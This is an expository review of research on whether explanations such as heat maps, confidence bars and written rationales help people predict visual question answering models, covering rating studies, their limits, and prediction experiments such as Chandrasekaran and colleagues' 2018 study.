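# Do explanations make visual question answering models more predictable to people? Human ratings, their limits, and behavioural tests

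## Visual question answering, explanations, and what "predictable" means

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a written question about an image. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, proposed the open form that most later work follows, in which both the question and the answer are in ordinary language. One intended use was helping people with impaired sight, who might photograph something and ask about it.

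*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) includes a photograph of a fire hydrant with a red body and a yellow cap. Asked what color the hydrant is, some people would answer "red" and others "red and yellow". The scoring rule of the first large VQA dataset allows for such disagreement. Agrawal and colleagues collected ten answers to each question from different people, and gave a system's answer full marks if at least three people had written the same thing, or a third of full marks if only one had. If six people wrote "red" and four wrote "red and yellow", either answer would earn full marks, while "yellow" would earn nothing. Anyone who has to predict a model's mistakes needs to know this rule, because it determines which answers count as mistakes.

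### From a list of answers to free text

The early VQA models discussed in later sections picked their answers from a fixed list instead of composing them. One neural network converted the image into numbers, a second did the same for the question, and a classifier combined the two to choose an answer. A model could not name a color that was missing from the list, even if the picture showed it. Agrawal and colleagues used the 1,000 most frequent answers in their dataset, which covered 82.67% of the answers in the training and validation data. *Learning Answer Embeddings for Visual Question Answering* (2018) reports that the usual list grew to around 3,000 answers for the second version of the dataset. Developers dropped from training any question whose right answer was not on the list.

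Cho, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *Unifying Vision-and-Language Tasks via Text Generation*, proposed generating the answer as text instead, with one training objective for VQA, captioning and several other tasks. Vision-language models now normally work this way, taking images and text as input and producing text. Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, describes such a model as an image encoder, a language model, and a connecting component that lets the language model use the encoded image. For VQA, the user prompts the model with a picture and a question, and the model writes a reply.

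The change makes it harder to measure whether people can predict a model's answers. With a fixed list, a participant picks an answer, and it either matches the model's or it doesn't. With free text, somebody has to decide whether "red", "It's red" and "mostly red, with a yellow top" are the same answer. *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (Ye, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that correctly named the airline on a parked jet as "Air France" but was marked wrong because the benchmark's reference answer was "Airfrance". A study that used this scoring would penalize a participant who had rightly expected the model to read the lettering.

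### What users see as an explanation

In this field, an explanation is anything a system shows its user as the reason for an answer. Five kinds recur in the experiments.

Attention maps show weights that the model itself computes. In many VQA models, each region of the image gets a weight that determines how much it contributes to the summary from which the model derives its answer. The weights add up to one, and drawing them over the image produces the map. The model in *Hierarchical Question-Image Co-Attention for Visual Question Answering* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2016) also computes weights for the words of the question, so a user might see "color" and "hydrant" highlighted next to the picture.

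Grad-CAM makes a heat map for one particular answer by working backwards from that answer's score. Late in the image network, the model has a stack of coarse grids, each recording where in the image some visual pattern occurs. Grad-CAM calculates how strongly each grid raises the answer's score, adds the grids together weighted by those strengths, and discards everything negative. Each possible answer therefore has its own map. In the example from Selvaraju and colleagues, the map for "red" covers the lower part of a hydrant, the map for "yellow" covers the cap, and the map for "yellow and red" covers the whole hydrant. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026) describes several methods for newer models that share the name but apply the calculation directly to attention weights, so two studies of "Grad-CAM" may have shown people rather different pictures.

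Confidence bars show how the model's probability is spread over its candidate answers. In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) drew bars for the five most likely answers but left off the answers themselves, because participants had to guess the model's answer. One tall bar indicates that the model strongly favors one answer, and five short bars indicate that no answer is far ahead of the others.

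Rationales are sentences that a model writes after its answer, such as "because the body of the hydrant is red". Researchers have built datasets to train models to write them. *A Comprehensive Survey on Visual Question Answering Datasets and Algorithms* (Kabir, Haque and colleagues, 2024) lists VQA-X, with explanations written by people, and the larger VQA-E, with automatically generated ones. Current vision-language models need only a prompt to write rationales. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) asks the model for a short answer and, in a second step, for the reason behind it.

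In chain-of-thought, the model writes out steps ("the hydrant has a red body and a yellow cap; the body is larger") before its answer. A language model generates each word based on the words before it, so these steps can affect the answer, unlike a rationale written afterwards. They may not have affected it in a given case.

### Five meanings of "a good explanation"

These kinds of explanation have different aims. *Multimodal Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Rodis, Sardianos and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes introspective explanations, which concern a model's internal logic, from justifications, which present its predictions in a form that people find easier to follow. A "good" explanation can therefore mean different things. Suppose a model answers "red" to the hydrant question and displays a heat map that is bright over the red body. Someone who calls this a good explanation may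 be making any of five claims, which need different studies to test them.

| Claim | In the hydrant case | Study it needs |
|---|---|---|
| People like it | Users are pleased with the heat map | A rating study, with opinions on a numbered scale |
| It is plausible | Users find it convincing that the red body led to "red" | A rating study that asks specifically how convincing the reason is, or a comparison with regions that people mark as relevant |
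| It is faithful | The red body did in fact lead to "red" | An experiment on the model: change the image and see whether the answer changes |
| It helps people predict the model | Having seen such maps, users guess better what the model will answer about other hydrants | A prediction study, in which participants guess while the model's answer is hidden |
| It helps people accept right answers and reject wrong ones | Users accept "red" here and reject "red" for a black hydrant | A reliance study, in which participants see the answer and decide whether to go along with it |

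A questionnaire can easily fail to separate how much people like an explanation from its plausibility, which is how convincing it seems to them. A user may enjoy a colorful map that highlights no particular part of the image, or find a long rationale convincing but wish it were shorter. Plausibility depends on the person's own idea of how to tell, for example, the color of a hydrant, and the model may reach its answer in some other way.

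Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the model's answer. Agrawal and colleagues noted that people can sometimes get a hydrant's color right without seeing the picture, and a model trained on many red hydrants can do the same. To discourage such shortcuts, the second VQA dataset pairs similar images that have different answers. Kabir and colleagues reproduce one pair in which the first hydrant is red and the second black. If a model answered "red" to both, a participant would probably rate its heat map over the first hydrant as plausible, but the heat map would be unfaithful because the red paint made no difference to the answer.

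To detect this, an experimenter covers parts of the image and runs the model again. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026), which applies the method to chest X-rays, sets two conditions for a faithful heat map: the model must use the image at all, and the map must highlight the regions that change the answer when covered. A model that answers "red" out of habit fails the first condition. A
patched photograph is an odd input, so the answer may change because of the patch itself. But the method does test the model, which asking people about the map cannot do. Researchers on text-only models had already argued over whether attention weights are a faithful explanation, as *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) recounts, and the dispute carried over to models that handle images.

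A faithful explanation can also look wrong. Chandrasekaran and colleagues warn that, when asked the color of a small object, the model in their experiment may answer with the dominant color of the scene. If the object were a fire hydrant, a faithful map for such an answer would spread over the wall and pavement around it. Many users would rate that map poorly, although it would reveal more about the model than a map that highlighted only the hydrant.

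Faithfulness doesn't guarantee that people can predict the model's answers either. Selvaraju and colleagues observe that a completely faithful explanation might be the full description of the model, which for a deep network nobody could take in. Even an accurate map of the hydrant leaves open whether the model will answer "red" or "red and yellow". Conversely, a rationale such as "fire hydrants are usually red" could teach a user to expect "red" even for the black hydrant, whether or not the model's computation used anything like that sentence.

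Predicting a model's answers and relying on them appropriately require different knowledge. Appropriate reliance means accepting the model's answer when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong; over-reliance means accepting it when it is wrong. A blind user who has learned that the model answers "red" to every hydrant question can predict those answers perfectly but can't tell a right "red" from a wrong one. Confidence bars might help with reliance but not prediction. Five short bars are a reason to distrust an answer, but without labels they don't show which color the model will name. Plausible explanations risk encouraging over-reliance. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) describes cases in which a model's attention falls on the right evidence but its answer is still wrong. A user given a dim photograph of the black hydrant, the answer "red" and a heat map squarely on the hydrant might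 well accept the answer because of the map.

### Measuring whether people can predict a model

People who work with a system for a while form a mental model of it, an idea of how it behaves that lets them predict what it will do. For the hydrant questions, this might be just "it answers red unless the picture very plainly shows another color". A mental model can be useful even if it doesn't describe the system's internals correctly. Researchers cannot observe a mental model directly, so they ask people to predict what the system will do and count how many predictions are correct.

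"Predictable" covers two tasks, both of which Chandrasekaran and colleagues used in their 2018 experiment on whether explanations make VQA models more predictable. In failure prediction, a participant sees the image and the question and guesses whether the model will answer correctly, without seeing its answer. In knowledge prediction, the participant guesses the exact answer. Someone may be confident that the model will get the color of a half-hidden hydrant wrong but have no idea which color it will name. An explanation could therefore improve one kind of guess without improving the other.

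Simulatability is how well an observer can predict a model's outputs. Definitions usually assume that the observer has the model's explanations to hand, as *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) does. That makes it easy to confuse a level with an effect. If participants guess 80 of 100 answers correctly with heat maps and 78 without them, the model is fairly predictable, but the heat maps account for only two of those answers. The quantity of interest is the simulation gain:

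simulation gain = prediction accuracy with the explanation − prediction accuracy without it

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calculates its simulatability score by the same subtraction but uses a trained model as the observer. The gain can be negative if an explanation misleads people.

Some papers use "simulatability" in other senses. *Believing without Seeing* uses it to mean whether an explanation offers enough evidence to justify the model's answer. A fluent rationale could score well on that measure without helping anyone predict the next answer. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) discusses the view that simulatability is a special case of faithfulness in which only people or AI judges may make the predictions. That view is reasonable if faithfulness means matching what the model does across many inputs, but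 it fits less well when the question is what caused one particular answer.

To measure what explanations add, a study needs a baseline condition in which people do the same task on the same kind of material but see no explanation. Many participants would guess "red" for a hydrant without help, and only a baseline shows how many.

In a between-subjects design, each participant works in only one condition, so one group sees heat maps and another does not. In a within-subjects design, the same people work in both conditions. This requires fewer participants because each person is compared with themselves, which largely cancels out differences in skill. However, participants learn about the model as they work, so someone who has answered fifty questions with heat maps takes that experience into the condition without them. Chandrasekaran and colleagues therefore allowed each worker to take part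 only once, and accepted that they would need as many people as tasks. The same problem affects a two-phase test like the one in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, which examines whether users predict better after they have seen explanations. If the explanations always come second, improvement from practice can look like an effect of the explanations. Alternating the order across participants spreads the practice evenly over the two conditions. It doesn't help if the explanations themselves teach something that people remember once the maps are gone, so separate groups are safer in that case.

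## Rating explanations, and whether the ratings can be trusted

In a rating study, people see an explanation and give their opinion of it. These opinions are the right evidence for two of the claims above, that people like an explanation and that they find it plausible. Researchers have also used ratings as evidence for the other claims, assuming that an explanation people call helpful has actually helped them. Several experiments have since tested that assumption.

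### Designing a rating study

Suppose the model answers "red" to the hydrant question and adds "because the body of the hydrant is red". An experimenter could ask raters whether the sentence justifies the answer, whether it is fluent, whether it is helpful, or whether the system that wrote it seems competent. These questions differ in how much the rater can check. Anyone who reads English can judge fluency, and anyone who sees the picture can judge whether the hydrant's body is red. Helpfulness is harder to judge because raters have to estimate how they would have done without the explanation. Raters judging competence have to generalize from one or a few answers to everything the system can do.

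When a rating scale has an odd number of points, people may choose the middle one because they are neutral or because they have no idea. *The Illusion of Competence* (Sieker, Junker and colleagues, 2024) used a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with a separate "I don't know" option to distinguish these cases. A four-point scale has no middle, so everyone must lean one way.

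Some researchers ask judges to compare explanations instead of rating them. In *Multimodal Explanations*, Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), who collected the VQA-X dataset, had three judges decide whether each of 1,000 generated explanations was better than, worse than or equivalent to one written by a person. The judges did not know which was which. For the researchers' best VQA model, at least two of the three judges found the generated explanation equivalent or better in 45.1% of cases. Comparisons cancel out differences between strict and lenient judges, but they don't measure absolute quality, and the result depends on how good the human explanations are.

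Experimenters also choose when to collect ratings and from whom. Participants can rate each explanation after seeing it, or give their overall impression in a questionnaire at the end of the session. Most raters are crowd workers recruited online. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, chose students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, because the explanations involved probabilities and other quantities.

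Finally, ratings depend on what the raters can see. Someone who sees a wrong answer may give its explanation a low rating, however clear the explanation is. Some studies therefore include only explanations of correct answers, and one experiment described later asked about helpfulness before showing the model's answer. Hiding the image changes the task more. In the user study in *Believing without Seeing*, participants judged whether an answer was correct from the question, the answer and the explanation. They couldn't check the explanation against the image, so they couldn't notice, for example, that it described a red hydrant when the photograph showed a black one.

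### The e-ViL protocol

Kayser, Camburu and colleagues (2021), in *e-ViL*, found that earlier studies of written explanations had used different questions, scales and scoring formulas, so nobody could compare their results. They combined the best existing practices into one protocol and applied it to four models on three datasets, including VQA-X. Crowd workers received ten questions at a time and went through the same steps for each:

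1. The worker sees the image and the question and picks an answer from three options. The experimenters know the right one and discard the worker's ratings for that question if the pick is wrong.
2. The worker sees two explanations of the right answer. A person wrote one and the model wrote the other, but the worker doesn't know which is which.
3. For each explanation, the worker answers the question "Given the image and the question, does the explanation justify the answer?" with yes, weak yes, weak no or no.
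4. For each explanation, the worker ticks any shortcomings: it justifies the answer insufficiently, it describes the image incorrectly, or it makes no sense.

Answering first makes workers think about the picture and lets the experimenters spot people who click at random. The web form also blocked contradictory responses, such as an unqualified yes with a shortcoming ticked. The human-written explanation gives all workers a common standard. Without it, a run of poor explanations could make a mediocre one look good. Workers rated only one model at a time, so that one model's explanations would not affect the ratings of another's.

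Three workers rated each explanation. The four responses count as 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the score is the average. For the human-written explanations in VQA-X, 66.3% of responses were yes, 25.1% weak yes, 4.5% weak no and 4.1% no, which gives:

0.663 × 1 + 0.251 × 2/3 + 0.045 × 1/3 + 0.041 × 0 ≈ 0.845

Even explanations written by people scored only 84.5 out of 100. On the same dataset, the researchers' own model, e-UG, scored 71.5, and the other three models scored between 63.2 and 67.1.

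Workers rated only explanations of correct answers, from a sample of 300 per model and dataset. Kayser and colleagues assumed for simplicity that an explanation of a wrong answer is always false, and scored it zero. A model's overall score is therefore its explanation score multiplied by its accuracy, which for e-UG on VQA-X is 0.715 × 0.805, or 57.6 out of 100. This is a sensible way to rank models, since a model can't do well by giving a few good explanations and many wrong answers. But it ignores the content of explanations for wrong answers, which matter most to anyone who wants to predict a model's errors. An explanation that revealed the mistake described earlier, in which a model names the dominant color of the scene, would still score zero.

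### The case for ratings

Ratings are cheap to collect. Kayser and colleagues paid $108 to $117 to evaluate one model on one dataset, or roughly seven cents per rating. A rating study also doesn't need a training phase, hidden answers or a control group that works without explanations.

Automatic measures cost even less, but they are poor substitutes for human ratings. They compare a generated explanation with a human-written one, but the same answer may have several good explanations. In an example from Kayser and colleagues, a girl may look happy because she is smiling broadly or because her team has just scored. The researchers checked ten automatic measures against human ratings of 3,566 generated explanations. BERTScore, which uses a language model to estimate how similar two texts are, did best overall, but its correlation with the ratings was only 0.293, where 1 would mean perfect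 agreement. On VQA-X alone, the best measure reached 0.438.

Raters can also point out what is wrong with an explanation. On VQA-X, they marked 20.0% of the generated explanations as untrue to the image, 15.4% as insufficient justification and 7.4% as nonsensical. An explanation such as "a woman is a woman" won't help anyone predict a model's answers, and a developer can find and fix such cases without running a prediction experiment.

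Satisfaction also matters because people who find explanations tedious or confusing are likely to stop reading them. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) criticise reliance on ratings but accept that trust and preference may indicate whether people will pay attention to a system and its explanations at all.

Ratings mislead when researchers infer more from them than the raters could know. The e-ViL instructions advised workers to think of their own explanation first and then judge the others against it. A high score therefore means that an explanation is plausible, in that it resembles one a person would give. RVT, one of the four models, shows that a plausible explanation may not be faithful to how the model reached its answer. In the version that Kayser and colleagues tested, one network chose the answer,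 and a separate language model, GPT-2, then wrote the explanation from the question, the answer and a list of objects detected in the image. GPT-2 had no access to the first network's workings, so its explanations could not be based on how that network had reached its answer. Workers still gave RVT the second-highest score on VQA-X, ahead of two models whose explanations drew on much fuller information about the image. Kayser and colleagues left faithfulness for future work.

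### A test with a planted fault

Normally nobody can check whether a rating of a system's abilities is correct. Even a VQA model's developers may not know whether it recognizes colors well, because a single answer can depend on color, shape, material and the layout of the scene at once. Sieker and colleagues got around this by disabling one ability. They gave VQA systems grayscale versions of the images, while participants saw the originals in color and didn't know about the change. Since the systems received no color information, they couldn't recognize colors. The researchers therefore knew the correct rating for that ability in advance, and could see whether explanations moved people's ratings toward it or away from it.

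They used photographs with everyday questions from VQA-X and computer-generated scenes of simple objects from CLEVR-X. A model called NLX-GPT answered questions from both datasets. PJ-X, the model that Park and colleagues had built, answered only VQA-X questions, and a third model, Uni-NLX, answered only CLEVR-X questions. All three models were trained on color images, and the researchers removed color only at testing. They kept only questions that a model answered correctly with the color image and incorrectly with the grayscale one, so each error could be attributed to the missing color. This left 128 items, half in each condition.

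The 160 participants were native English speakers with normal color vision. All of them saw the image, the question and the system's answer, and half also saw its explanation. Each person judged 32 items, for 5,120 judgments in all. For every item, participants said whether the answer was correct and then rated, from 1 to 5, whether the system correctly recognized colors, shapes and materials, whether it understood the general scene, and whether it was competent overall. Those who saw explanations also rated how fluent each one was and how well it fitted the answer and the image.

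Sieker and colleagues expected the explanations to expose the fault. Their five hypotheses fared as follows:

| Comparison | Expected | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Grayscale against color input, answers only | All ratings lower with grayscale | All lower |
| Grayscale against color input, with explanations | Only color ability and overall competence clearly lower with grayscale | All lower |
| Abilities in the grayscale condition, answers only | Similar ratings for all | Color slightly lower than the other abilities |
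| Abilities in the grayscale condition, with explanations | Color lower than the rest | Color lower, but by a small margin |
| Grayscale condition, with explanations against without | Competence higher, color ability the same or lower | Both higher |

The last row is the important one. When the systems had no color information, explanations raised the ratings of every ability, including the one that the systems lacked. These are the average ratings in the grayscale condition, first without explanations and then with them:

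| Model and dataset | Color ability | Shape ability | Overall competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLX-GPT, VQA-X | 1.73 → 2.36 | 2.23 → 2.70 | 1.64 → 1.96 |
| PJ-X, VQA-X | 1.71 → 2.25 | 2.08 → 2.53 | 1.60 → 1.88 |
| NLX-GPT, CLEVR-X | 1.69 → 1.93 | 2.08 → 2.95 | 1.68 → 2.13 |
| Uni-NLX, CLEVR-X | 1.84 → 2.27 | 2.31 → 2.89 | 1.91 → 2.21 |

Participants who saw explanations credited the systems with more ability than those who saw the same wrong answers without explanations, though they were no more likely to accept the answers. People marked 88% of the grayscale answers as incorrect without explanations and 90% with them. They also noticed that the explanations didn't match the pictures, and rated the explanations between 1.53 and 2.02 on average for consistency with the image.

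One item suggests why. NLX-GPT was asked "What season is it?" about a photograph. It answered "summer" when it had the color image. With the grayscale image it answered "fall", "because the trees are green and the grass is dry", although that image contained no green. Sieker and colleagues think that the systems guessed colors from the question or the context, such as green for trees. A user who reads a fitting color word in an explanation has some reason to conclude that the system sees color. The higher rating was therefore reasonable, but raters had no way to know that the explanation was unfaithful.

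With explanations, participants found the systems less incompetent, but their average ratings of color ability and competence stayed on the "disagree" side of the scale. On CLEVR-X, explanations also helped them identify color as the weak point. For NLX-GPT, the gap between the shape and color ratings widened from 0.39 to 1.02 points, while on VQA-X it narrowed from 0.50 to 0.34. The questions may explain the difference, since 59 of the 64 CLEVR-X items mentioned color and only three of the 64 VQA-X items did.

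Sieker and colleagues conclude that explanations make a system look more competent regardless of how well it performs, but their results for color images, where every answer was right, don't support this. Averaged over the four pairs of model and dataset, the competence rating for these images was 4.48 without explanations and 4.29 with them. Most of the drop came from PJ-X, whose rating fell from 4.50 to 3.71. Participants also rated its explanations as the least fluent and the least consistent with the image. So raters do penalize weak explanations, at least when the answer is right.

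An automatic evaluation would not have revealed the fault. Sieker and colleagues used BERTScore to compare the generated explanations with human-written ones, and the scores for color and grayscale input never differed by more than 0.02. For NLX-GPT on VQA-X, both were 0.72. Human ratings of the same systems, however, lay near opposite ends of the scale. BERTScore correlated weakly with the ratings on VQA-X (0.20 to 0.30) and not significantly on CLEVR-X.

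The experiment used models that are old and small by current standards. NLX-GPT combines an image encoder with a reduced version of GPT-2, and its developers had trained it on human-written explanations. The researchers deliberately left out general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT, so the result may not carry over to current vision-language models. They also tested only one kind of fault.

More seriously, the answers were always wrong in the grayscale condition and always right in the color condition, so the ratings can't separate what participants thought of a system's color vision from their reactions to wrong answers. Those reactions probably also lowered the ratings for shape and material. The experiment doesn't show how people would rate a color-blind system that happened to guess correctly.

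Participants also saw items from different systems mixed together. This kept them from getting used to one system's style, but also from learning how it tended to behave. Someone who asked the same faulty system thirty color questions might well discover the problem. Participants who saw explanations answered three questions about those explanations before rating the system's abilities, which may have affected the ratings.

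### Do ratings predict performance?

Sieker and colleagues collected opinions but didn't ask anyone to predict the systems' answers. Hase and Bansal collected both ratings and predictions, although their models worked with text and tables instead of images. One model classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other estimated whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers compared five kinds of explanation, including LIME, which lists the words or attributes that weighed most in a prediction; a prototype method, which points to a similar known case; and a composite of several kinds. Thirty-two students, some of whom took part twice, gave 2,166 responses in 39 tests.

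In the part of the experiment that involved ratings, students saw an input and the model's prediction for it, then guessed what the model would predict for an edited version, such as a film review with "sucks" changed to "bothers". They went through the set once without explanations and once with explanations of the original predictions. In the second round, they also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it revealed the reasons for the model's prediction, regardless of whether that prediction was correct.

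Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students predicted more accurately where they had rated explanations highly. For the reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in the chance of a correct prediction with a 95% confidence interval of −2.9 to +5.2 percentage points. For the income data, the interval was −2.6 to +5.3.

Methods with higher average ratings did not consistently produce larger simulation gains. LIME on the income data had the highest rating, 5.36, and a clear gain of 11.25 percentage points. The composite method was among the best rated for both kinds of data, at 4.47 and 5.10, but its gains of 3.8 and 0.3 points were statistically indistinguishable from zero. The prototype method had the lowest rating on the income data, 4.20, but was the only method that clearly improved predictions about edited inputs, by 9.5 points across the two kinds of data.

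This is weaker evidence against ratings than it may seem. The data don't rule out an increase of five points for each step on the scale, which would add up to about 30 points between the lowest and highest ratings. Hase and Bansal point out that they have not shown there is no association. They also compared ratings with correct predictions, not with simulation gain. A student could rate an explanation poorly and still predict correctly because the item was easy.

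Buçinca and colleagues studied decisions by asking participants to judge from photographs of 24 meals whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI recommended answers and was wrong about a quarter of the meals. Its explanations either showed four plates that it had put in the same category or listed the main ingredients that it had recognized. Of the 102 people in the analysis, 65 saw both kinds of explanation, each for twelve meals, 19 saw recommendations without explanations, and 18 worked without the AI.

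Among people who saw both versions of the AI, 63% preferred the one with ingredient lists, 65% trusted it more and 68% found it more helpful. When the AI was right, participants did about equally well with either, answering 81% of questions correctly with ingredient lists and 78% with example plates. When it was wrong, they answered 48% correctly with ingredient lists and 63% with example plates. People therefore over-relied on the AI more with the explanations they liked and trusted more. Buçinca and colleagues repeated the experiment with almost the same setup and got the same main results.

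Some of the ratings matched performance. Participants who saw either kind of explanation trusted the AI more than those who saw only recommendations, and they were also more accurate (74% correct against 68%). But the ratings did not match the difference in performance between the two kinds of explanation, which is the comparison a designer has to make. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds, and the difference appeared only when the researchers looked separately at the meals the AI had got wrong.

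Preferences also changed with the task. In another experiment, 183 participants saw the same meals with nearly the same explanations but had to predict the AI's decision. This time 62% preferred the example plates. Buçinca and colleagues suspect the reason is mental effort. People who have to predict the AI must study its explanations, so they favor the kind that is easier to take in, while people making their own decisions can skip an explanation that looks demanding and accept the recommendation.

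Prediction accuracy in that experiment was 64% with either kind of explanation, even though people coped with the AI's errors differently depending on which kind they saw. Neither a prediction study nor a rating study can substitute for a reliance study.

### What a rating can support

Whether ratings are informative may depend on the explanations being rated. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 200 people predicted how a simulated AI would classify curves on a graph. A heat map marked the stretch of each curve that supposedly determined its classification. For one group, the heat map covered the right stretch. For three other groups, the researchers shifted it so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it was in the right place. Participants practiced on 20 curves with feedback, then made predictions for 20 more without feedback.

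Participants' prediction accuracy was 69% with the correct heat maps, but only 54% and 53% in the two groups with the least accurate ones. Guessing would give 50%, so accuracy lost most of its advantage over guessing. The share of participants who agreed that they understood how the AI worked fell by only about a third, from 59% to 40% and 37%, although nobody in the two least accurate groups predicted more than three quarters of the curves correctly. Confidence also rose far more than accuracy in an experiment described later.

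Among people who had correct heat maps, those who predicted better tended to give higher ratings, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.43 for the five statements they rated. In the other groups, most correlations were close to zero, partly because almost everyone in the two worst groups was guessing, so their skill varied little. But the correlations were already mostly gone at 85%, where some participants still predicted well. The analysis was exploratory and involved no photographs or questions. If the pattern holds for VQA, ratings are most informative when the explanations are faithful, but users can't verify whether they are.

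Baer and colleagues also found that the five ratings correlated strongly with one another, with coefficients between 0.65 and 0.83. People asked separately about helpfulness, completeness and understanding may therefore mostly be reporting one general impression each time.

The wording of a question can still matter. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) had 189 people practice choosing the best age at which to claim a US Social Security pension. One group received empty explanations, such as that filing at 70 would bring the most benefits in the long run. Another received usable ones, such as that a person with a long lifespan should file later to get higher monthly payments. On a later test, the group with usable explanations missed the best age by an average of 2.52 years, compared with 3.05 years for the group with empty ones. Both groups were about equally satisfied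 with the AI.

Agreement with statements such as "I enjoyed the AI agent" was almost unrelated to people's errors on the test. People who agreed more strongly that the practice had prepared them well tended to make smaller errors (correlation −0.39). However, they gave these ratings after the test, during which they had seen the size of each error, so they may have been reporting how well they had done. Asking before people see their results would better test whether they can judge their own understanding.

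A rating can support a claim about anything the rater could check. People who can see the image can judge whether a rationale is readable, describes the image correctly and gives a reason they would accept. They can also say which format they prefer for the task they have just done. They can't tell from the explanation alone whether it is faithful, and their approval is weak evidence that they could predict the model's behaviour or would reject its wrong answers.

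Testing those abilities requires a task that people can get right or wrong, and an experimenter can easily combine such a task with a questionnaire. *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (2026) describes a study in which 17 participants worked with a model's explanations before rating faithfulness, trust and usability on seven-point scales. In one task, they answered questions about documents using only the model's visual explanations. They answered correctly in 88% of the cases where the model had been right and in 15% of those where it had been wrong.

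## Asking people to predict the model: the 2018 experiment

Chandrasekaran and colleagues collected predictions instead of ratings. They asked workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to predict what a VQA model would do, some with explanations and some without. *It Takes Two to Tango* (Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the work, describes parts of the procedure in more detail.

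### A model with regular habits

The researchers used the co-attention model by Lu and colleagues, described earlier, and nicknamed it Vicki. Vicki was trained on 248,349 pairs of images and questions and chose from 1,000 possible answers. Its accuracy on the dataset's test questions was 62.2%, compared with 83.3% for people. It always gave the same answer to the same image and question, so each person's prediction of its answer was either right or wrong.

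Many of the model's errors followed a pattern. About half the time, its answer stopped changing after it had processed only half of the question. It tended to answer "yes" to yes/no questions, "white" to questions about color and "2" to questions beginning "How many". It also had no way to reject a question, so when asked the color of the grass in pictures without grass, it answered "blue" if blue was the dominant color. Most people would not expect this behavior in advance, but they might notice it after enough examples.

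### Failure prediction and knowledge prediction

In the failure prediction task, workers guessed whether the model would answer correctly. The researchers hid the model's answer because workers could otherwise have checked it against the picture. In the 2017 version, an answer counted as correct if it matched at least three of the ten human answers, the dataset's threshold for full marks.

For knowledge prediction, workers chose the model's exact answer from a drop-down list of all 1,000 possibilities, which suggested completions as they typed.

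Both tasks used the same seven questions, each of which occurs more than 100 times in the validation part of the dataset. The questions were about the kind of animal in the image, the kind of room, what the people were doing, how many people there were, the time, the color of the umbrella and whether it was raining.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues sampled 100 images for each question. For failure prediction, they used images about which someone had originally asked that question. For knowledge prediction, they used random images, so a worker might have to predict the model's answer to a question about an umbrella's color when the picture showed an empty kitchen. They cite an estimate that the question doesn't apply to the image in about 79% of such random pairs.

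The researchers wanted to test whether people understood the model's behavior across a wide variety of inputs. Irrelevant pairs, in which the question doesn't apply to the picture, are useful for this because workers can't predict the model's answer just by looking at the picture. If the question asks what color the umbrella is and the picture shows a red one, someone who knows nothing about the model can say "red" and will often match its answer. When the picture has no umbrella, they need to know something about the model to predict what it will say. Failure prediction can't use such pairs because a question about a missing umbrella has no correct answer.

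This choice has two drawbacks. The tasks used different images, so differences between their results may come from the images as well as the kind of guess. The knowledge prediction results also mostly concern questions that an ordinary user would have no reason to ask.

### Training, testing and pay

Each worker had a single question, which was asked about each of the 100 images. Keeping the question constant made it easier to notice how the model's answers varied with the image. Workers trained on the first 50 images and were tested on the other 50.

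After each training guess, workers in the instant feedback condition saw whether the model had answered correctly (in failure prediction) or what it had answered (in knowledge prediction). They also saw a running score and could scroll back through earlier images. The feedback and the score disappeared in the test phase, and only test guesses counted toward the results.

Workers without feedback also went through all 100 images, so they had as much practice with the task as those with feedback. The comparison therefore largely isolates the effect of seeing the model's behavior, though the running score may also have made people try harder.

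In total, 280 workers gave 28,000 responses. A session took about 10 minutes for failure prediction and 24 minutes for knowledge prediction. Workers earned $3 on average, plus a bonus that depended on their score and averaged $0.44. The bonus gave them a reason to think about each guess.

### What people learned from feedback

| Test accuracy | Failure prediction | Knowledge prediction |
|---|---|---|
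| Always giving the most common response | 58.29% ("correct") | 13.4% ("no") |
| Always giving the model's most common answer to that question | Not applicable | 31.43% |
| People without feedback | 62.66% | 21.27% |
| People with feedback | 75.75% | 51.11% |
| Gain from feedback | 13.09 points | 29.84 points |

Fifty examples with feedback made people much better at both tasks. The gain in knowledge prediction was larger, partly because untrained workers didn't know which of the 1,000 answers the model gave most often. One of them commented that the model could only round the time to the nearest number, when it usually answered with words such as "daytime".

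The most informative baseline in the table is 31.43%, which is about what someone would score if they had learned only that the model usually says "no" to "Is it raining?" and "kitchen" to "What room is this?" Workers with feedback scored almost 20 points more, so they must also have learned how the answer depended on the picture. For the question about the number of people, Chandrasekaran and colleagues report that workers realized the model was bad at detailed counting and based its answer on the rough layout of the scene.

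The scoring may have understated how well some workers understood the model, because they also had to guess its wording. One worker complained about having to choose between "night" and "night time", and lost points for picking the wrong one.

In 2017, Chandrasekaran and colleagues also tried a different kind of training for knowledge prediction. Fourteen workers saw groups of 4 to 16 images to which the model had given the same answer, and had to guess that answer. During training they got 68.7% right, compared with 49.3% for people who trained on single images. But on the test, which used single images for everyone, they got 41.6% and the single-image group got 51.1%. Training scores are therefore a poor measure of what people have learned. The researchers suspect that looking for what a group of pictures has in common distracted people from the details of each one.

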